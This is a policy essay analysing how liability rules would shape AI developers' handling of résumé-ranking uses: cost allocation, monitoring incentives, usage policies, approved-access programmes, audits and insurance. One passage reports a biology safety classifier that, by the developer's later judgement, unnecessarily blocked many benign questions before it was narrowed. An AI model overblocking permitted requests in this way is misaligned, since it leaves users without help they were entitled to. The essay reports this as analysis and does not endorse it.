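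### The cheapest place to prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to spend on prevention until further prevention would cost more than the harm it avoids.

Who can address a fault in the résumé ranker most cheaply depends on the fault. If the model scores identical résumés lower under women's names, the developer might correct this once for $500,000, whereas 200 vendors that each spent $20,000 on workarounds would spend $4 million. If the fault is a lack of human review, the employer can detect it more cheaply, because it already knows whether its recruiter opened the résumés, while the developer would have to collect records from thousands of employers to find out. A law that made the developer pay for every fault, or for none, would assign one of these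 two faults to the party that would spend more to address it.

In the SafeRent case, for example, landlords could not adjust the company's score to account for a housing voucher, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented the renters. A landlord who noticed the fault could only ignore the score, but SafeRent could have changed the formula for everyone.

After the law assigns liability, contracts can shift its cost to another party. A liable developer can demand an indemnity from the vendor, and the vendor can charge the employer more. This works well enough if everyone can pay and the cost ends up with a party that can prevent the harm. Klyman doubts that the cost usually ends up there, arguing that usage policies shift responsibility and liability to users who are often poorly placed to carry out the duties. The August 2023 business terms of OpenAI (2023) made customers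 "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", including any human review. It is sensible to give customers the duty to review, but a vendor can't repair a closed model that treats names differently.

### What a million résumés earn

Scoring one résumé might take 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. (A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word.) At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the developer would earn 1.35 cents per résumé, or $13,500 per million résumés. SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. If the developer had about a 0.6% chance of having to pay a settlement of that size, its expected loss would equal the revenue from a million résumés.

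Many current models cost less. The table uses OpenAI's standard prices from November 2026 and the October prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The price of GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, comes from a separate OpenAI list.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Revenue from a million résumés | Probability of a $2.275 million loss that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $450 | 0.02% |
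| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $4,500 | 0.20% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $9,000 | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $18,000 | 0.79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $36,000 | 1.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $45,000 | 2.0% |

The real thresholds are lower, because revenue isn't profit and because Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that can wait. A ranker that runs overnight could use that discount.

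These figures assume the worst case, in which the developer pays the whole settlement and recovers nothing. To relax that, divide the revenue by the developer's net loss, which is the settlement multiplied by the developer's share and by the fraction that the vendor doesn't reimburse. For a ranker that uses GPT-6.2 Sol:

| Developer's share | Vendor reimburses | Revenue at stake | Developer's net loss | Probability that cancels the revenue |
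|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nothing | $9,000 | $2,275,000 | 0.40% |
| 100% | 80% | $9,000 | $455,000 | 2.0% |
| 10% | Nothing | $9,000 | $227,500 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 80% | $9,000 | $45,500 | 20% |
| 100% | Nothing | $60,000 | $2,275,000 | 2.6% |
| 10% | Nothing | $60,000 | $227,500 | 26% |

The last two rows count everything the vendor spends with the developer in a year, which is the right comparison if a ban on ranking would make the vendor move all its products to another company. If the vendor stayed, the developer would lose only the $9,000. For an account worth $1 million a year, a loss of $227,500 would be less than the revenue even if the loss were certain.

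A settlement would probably also grow with the number of people affected. The U.S. District Court of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) defines the race-based class as Black and Hispanic voucher holders who were refused housing in Massachusetts because of their score, from May 2020 onwards. That class covers a single state, but a vendor that ranks applicants across the country might score 100 million résumés and bring in only $900,000.

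A developer could also lose money on a claim it wins. If a successful defence costs $1 million and nobody reimburses the developer, a 0.9% chance of being sued cancels the $9,000. This is probably the larger worry for now, because the legal theories against developers are weak but a court might take years to reject them.

The developer could charge for this risk instead of banning the use. A 0.5% chance of losing $2.275 million comes to $11,375, or 1.1 cents per résumé. That would raise the price from 0.9 cents to 2 cents, but employers would hardly notice, because a thirty-second human review costs 33 cents at the wage assumed earlier. However, developers charge by the token and don't track which tokens come from résumés, and a surcharge on all traffic would make translators pay for the risks of hiring. To charge only hiring vendors, the developer has to know who they are, which is one of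 the better commercial arguments for an approved channel. OpenAI already bills one such channel separately. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for approved security work, costs $20 and $100 per million tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, though the price list doesn't link the difference to legal risk.

Averages are also a poor guide when nobody knows the probability, which might be 0.01% or 5%. Losses would cluster, because a ruling that a developer acts as an employer's agent would invite similar claims over its other vendors. A company that could absorb one settlement may still refuse a risk it can't estimate.

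### The knowledge problem

Monitoring reduces violations, but it also changes what a plaintiff can prove. A developer that doesn't monitor is better protected against claims that it aided discrimination, but its failure to monitor may make it liable for negligence. A lawyer's advice on monitoring therefore depends on which claim the lawyer is more worried about.

Suppose a developer has 100 vendors that use its model to rank job applicants, and five of them tell the model to mark down older people. Without monitoring, the developer doesn't know about any of the five, but with it, the developer finds four. If it closes those accounts within a week, only the fifth remains, and the developer has evidence that it acts on what it finds. If it leaves them open, it has created proof that it knew about all four. Monitoring is therefore dangerous mainly to a developer that won't act on the results.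 At $60,000 an account, closing the four would cost the developer $240,000 a year, which gives it a real incentive to leave them open.

Ambiguous warnings are harder to handle. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 10,940 conversations, of which fewer than 2% were violations. If reviewers read only 1,000, the developer holds 9,940 unread warnings. A court might well decide that an unread flag doesn't count as knowledge of a violation, but the developer would rather avoid the dispute. It can mostly do so by checking accounts instead of conversations, which leaves 100 vendors to question, few enough for a small team.

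Legislators could remove much of developers' incentive to avoid learning how their models are used by protecting those that investigate and act within a fixed period, and by treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge. Texas's 60-day period for correcting violations partly does this, but it rewards correction after the attorney general complains and does little to reward looking for violations earlier. Without some such protection, more liability based on what developers know could lead them to monitor less than they do now.

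### Written restrictions

New contract terms cost a developer almost nothing, so they are the most likely first response to any new liability. The policies that Klyman collected provide some evidence of this. More than 40 of the 127 prohibited uses concern content that may be illegal, which Klyman attributes partly to developers wanting to reduce their liability. But 26 of the 30 policies prohibited misinformation or disinformation, while only 21 prohibited child sexual abuse material, which is a far clearer legal danger. Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk. A newspaper story about a biased ranker might therefore lead a developer to change its usage policy faster than a lawsuit would.

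Developers that release model weights openly averaged 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for other developers. One of Klyman's explanations is that a prohibition burdens a developer less when the developer can't enforce it. Others are that open developers often reuse standard licences, and that the average excludes many open developers with no policy. If the enforcement explanation is right, the length of a policy is a poor measure of protection, and an applicant gains little when a developer responds to liability by adding another paragraph to its policy.

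Restrictions have practical uses beyond appearances. Honest vendors can use them to decide what to build, and they give the developer grounds to claim under an indemnity. Where the employer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, a clear written duty that applies to the employer may be the only useful contribution the developer can make.

### Technical blocking

Developers can block broadly first and refine later, as Anthropic did with biology. It released its Claude Fable 5 model with a very broad biology classifier because, as it later explained, waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then consulted experts and rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the change cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which the safeguard fires and the user doesn't get the model's normal answer,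 by about 85%. By Anthropic's later judgement, the first version had unnecessarily blocked many questions about lab results and symptoms.

A developer may reasonably block some legitimate requests when failing to block a harmful one could help someone make a biological weapon. Failing to block a harmful request to rank job applicants can also do serious damage, but an employer can reopen a vacancy or a court can order compensation, and most requests to rank applicants are permitted.

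A developer worried about liability should start with narrow blocks, such as refusing an instruction to mark down applicants over 50, because these are the cases where it would be hardest to claim ignorance.

### OpenAI's abandoned application review

OpenAI once ran an approved channel for all applications, requiring customers to submit each one for review and wait for approval before launching it. The change log in its usage policies records detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and a reorganisation around "App Review" a year later. From 25 October 2022, customers could launch an application as soon as they had submitted it, provided that it complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications. Under its February 2023 policy, the company might ask for changes if it discovered that a product broke the rules, and might suspend an account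 for repeated or serious violations.

OpenAI's log doesn't include a reason for the change. The expected volume of applications is a plausible one, since ChatGPT came out three weeks after registration ended and the number of products built on OpenAI's models was about to grow quickly. A reviewer who spends two hours on each application can handle about 1,000 a year, so 100,000 applications would need 100 reviewers, not counting reviews of updates. Reviewing only products that make or recommend consequential decisions would be much more manageable, since one person working at the same pace could review 500 hiring products in six months.

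The history is therefore weak evidence against an approved channel for hiring. A developer abandoned a review process that covered every product, including tweet generators, but that is little help in judging whether it could review a short list of risky ones.

### Today's approved channels

Developers have since returned to requiring approval in advance for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

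The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for verified security professionals. The lowest of its three tiers covers defensive work and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two days. The second tier covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's own systems. Anthropic aims to decide on these within two weeks but currently takes longer because of demand. The third covers the riskiest tests of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Most must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse.

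Approval covers only internal work. A company needs a further approval for each product or service it offers customers, and serving them without one is grounds for removal. For defensive work, Anthropic accepts "constrained" products, which don't let customers direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. The résumé ranker would count as constrained if it showed recruiters a processed score and explanation instead of the model's raw answer.

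OpenAI relies more on contract terms. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to warrant that its application is accurate, to use the models only for approved research, to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms. OpenAI's equivalent cyber terms remove the usual limits on the customer's liability and allow only the customer's own staff to use the access, which would rule out a vendor like the ranker's. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower still and is limited to select institutions that already have service agreements. Outside these programmes, OpenAI relies on the case-by-case exceptions in its usage policy.

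Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer a programme for hiring, credit, housing or benefits. Anthropic's usage policy gives only the cyber and life sciences programmes as examples, and OpenAI's price list includes approved-access models for the same two fields. The list also includes a legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra, at the ordinary price and with no approved-access label.

The reason is probably that the existing programmes unlock work that the models otherwise refuse, while any vendor with an ordinary account can already have a model score résumés and would gain nothing by applying. To attract vendors, a hiring channel would have to offer something else, such as advance notice of model changes, a share of the legal risk, or the technical help that the EU's Article 25(4) will require from December 2027. Alternatively, the developer could block ranking for everyone outside the channel,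 with the drawbacks already described.

Much of the machinery would carry over:

| Condition in an existing programme | Equivalent for a résumé ranker |
|---|---|
| Evidence of competence, such as a redacted test report (Anthropic, cyber) | Paired-test results, and outcome tests where the vendor has the data |
| Separate approval for each customer-facing product (Anthropic, cyber) | Approval of the standing instructions and the screen that recruiters see |
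| Data retention (Anthropic, cyber) | Retention of instructions and review counts, without résumés |
| Notice of misuse within 24 hours (OpenAI, biology) | Prompt notice of any employer that skips human review |
| Indemnity for use that breaks the terms (OpenAI, both) | The same, with proof that the vendor can pay |

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how a customer applies an approval to chosen workspaces rather than its whole account. A vendor could keep its ranker in one workspace, so the developer could price and monitor that product without inspecting the vendor's other work.

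However, approval can increase a developer's legal liability, because a developer that checks the ranker's instructions looks more like a participant in the product than one that only sells access to the model. Suppose ordinary access carries a 0.2% chance of a SafeRent-sized loss per million résumés, and the developer would bear 10% of that loss. Its expected cost is $455. If checking the product halves the chance of a loss but triples the developer's share to 30%, its expected cost rises to about $680. Checking would have to cut the chance by more than two-thirds to lower the developer's expected cost. Approved channels are therefore likely to reduce a developer's expected liability only if courts or legislators give it credit for careful checking.

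### Certification, audits and insurance

An outside certifier would make the developer less directly involved and could spread the cost of reviews. Without one, a vendor that uses three developers' models would go through three reviews of much the same product.

New York City's audit law is the best test so far of outside checks on hiring tools, and the results are discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit reports and notices that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rate of compliance is unknown, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, and an employer with no covered tool has nothing to publish. A developer that relied on audits should decide which products need one rather than leave that to employers.

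The audits compare results only by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would miss the age discrimination that the plaintiffs allege in *Mobley v. Workday*. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. A useful certificate for the ranker would cover age, set a threshold that triggers further investigation, and identify the model version and instructions that the auditor tested.

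Insurers could encourage testing by charging less to cover products that pass good tests, but they may prefer not to cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies don't normally cover employment discrimination, so the exclusions would affect a tool that ranks job applicants more if insurers added them to employment practices or professional liability policies.

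Such an exclusion would affect the developer by weakening the vendor's indemnity. A vendor with $300,000 of its own and $2 million of insurance could reimburse all of a SafeRent-sized loss. Without the insurance, it could reimburse about 13%, and about a 0.46% chance of such a loss would again be enough to cancel the developer's $9,000. Exclusions could therefore push developers towards restrictions even if the law on developers' liability stayed the same. A developer can check this risk by asking vendors of hiring tools for their insurance certificates.

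### Developers that enter the hiring business

A developer might also become a vendor. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a jobs platform that would use AI to match employers with candidates, and a spokesperson said it could be ready by mid-2026, according to Fortune (2025). The platform does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025) also describes OpenAI's related plan to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. OpenAI launched its first certification courses in December 2025.

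Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive behind the plan, said candidates would show their skills with a certificate, "and then us being able to match them" with employers, in remarks quoted by Built In. That would expose OpenAI to much more legal risk than selling access to a model. The judge in *Mobley* rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because it didn't find jobs for people, which is the purpose of OpenAI's platform. OpenAI would also choose the matching criteria and sell a certificate that might affect the results. Anyone testing outcomes would need to check whether people who don't have time for a course lose out, and whether they belong disproportionately to any protected group.

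The same position makes prevention easier. The operator of a jobs platform can see which candidates it showed to employers and may learn whom they hired, so it can run outcome tests that a model supplier can't. It would also earn far more than 0.9 cents from each match, which would leave money for testing and review. Liability therefore suits a developer's own product better than its general model access, and is less likely to lead to a ban there.

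A developer with its own hiring platform would have a conflict of interest if it also approved rival vendors. Klyman found that 16 of the 30 developers prohibited customers from using their models to build a competing service. A vendor would have good reason to complain if its application went unanswered for months while the developer promoted its own platform. Outside certification, or published criteria and deadlines, would make favouritism harder.

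### Small firms, open-weight models and certificates as shields

Advance approval tends to favour large firms because much of its cost is fixed. If checking a résumé ranker costs $3,000, that adds 3 cents per résumé for a vendor that scores 100,000 a year and 0.03 cents for one that scores 10 million. A small vendor can bear 3 cents, but a new one will find it harder to provide evidence, since it has no customers and so no hiring outcomes to show. Anthropic's cyber programme offers a partial answer. It lets a small testing firm without the usual accreditations qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and one recent piece of client work. A hiring programme could similarly accept paired tests at first and ask for outcome data after a year, though it would still exclude the newest firms.

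A second objection is that vendors will switch to open-weight models. Judging by the figures above, a risk surcharge probably wouldn't drive many of them away, because the model is a small part of the cost of hiring, but a strictly enforced requirement for human review might. The least careful vendors would leave first, which would reduce the developers' own risk without helping applicants.

The third objection is that an employer might cite a certificate to dismiss a complaint, and a recruiter who has seen the badge may defer to the scores even more readily. A certificate also goes out of date when the vendor changes its instructions or the developer retires a model, so it should expire at that point. The certifier should publish the results behind it, and courts should treat it as evidence of care at the time of the test, never as a bar to a claim. If legislators gave certified products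 immunity, vendors would seek out the most lenient certifier, and applicants could be worse off than with no scheme.

### What would prove the predictions wrong

The form of liability probably matters more than its size. Moderate liability with workable indemnities favours written restrictions, which cost little and pass the cost of liability on to customers. If liability depends on what developers know, they have a reason to monitor less. Approved channels are most likely under a rule that credits developers for reasonable checks. The prediction about written restrictions is the safest, since developers already behave that way. The one about monitoring is the least certain, because no court has ruled on what a classifier's flag proves.

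| Prediction | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Developers will answer a first serious claim with tighter terms and broader indemnities | Developers leave their terms alone, or agree to cover vendors' discrimination claims |
| Developers will block narrow abuses but not résumé ranking as a whole | A major developer blocks ranking by default for more than six months |
| Monitoring will shrink if courts treat unresolved flags as knowledge | Developers expand it after such a ruling, without any new legal protection |
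| A hiring channel will attract vendors only if it brings a benefit or the law requires one | Many vendors join a channel while ordinary access remains equally good and no law favours approval |
| Insurance exclusions will lead developers to restrict hiring uses | Exclusions spread to vendors' policies and developers' terms for hiring stay the same |
| Developers will accept more responsibility for hiring products that they sell themselves | A developer launches one and leaves testing and legal risk to employers |
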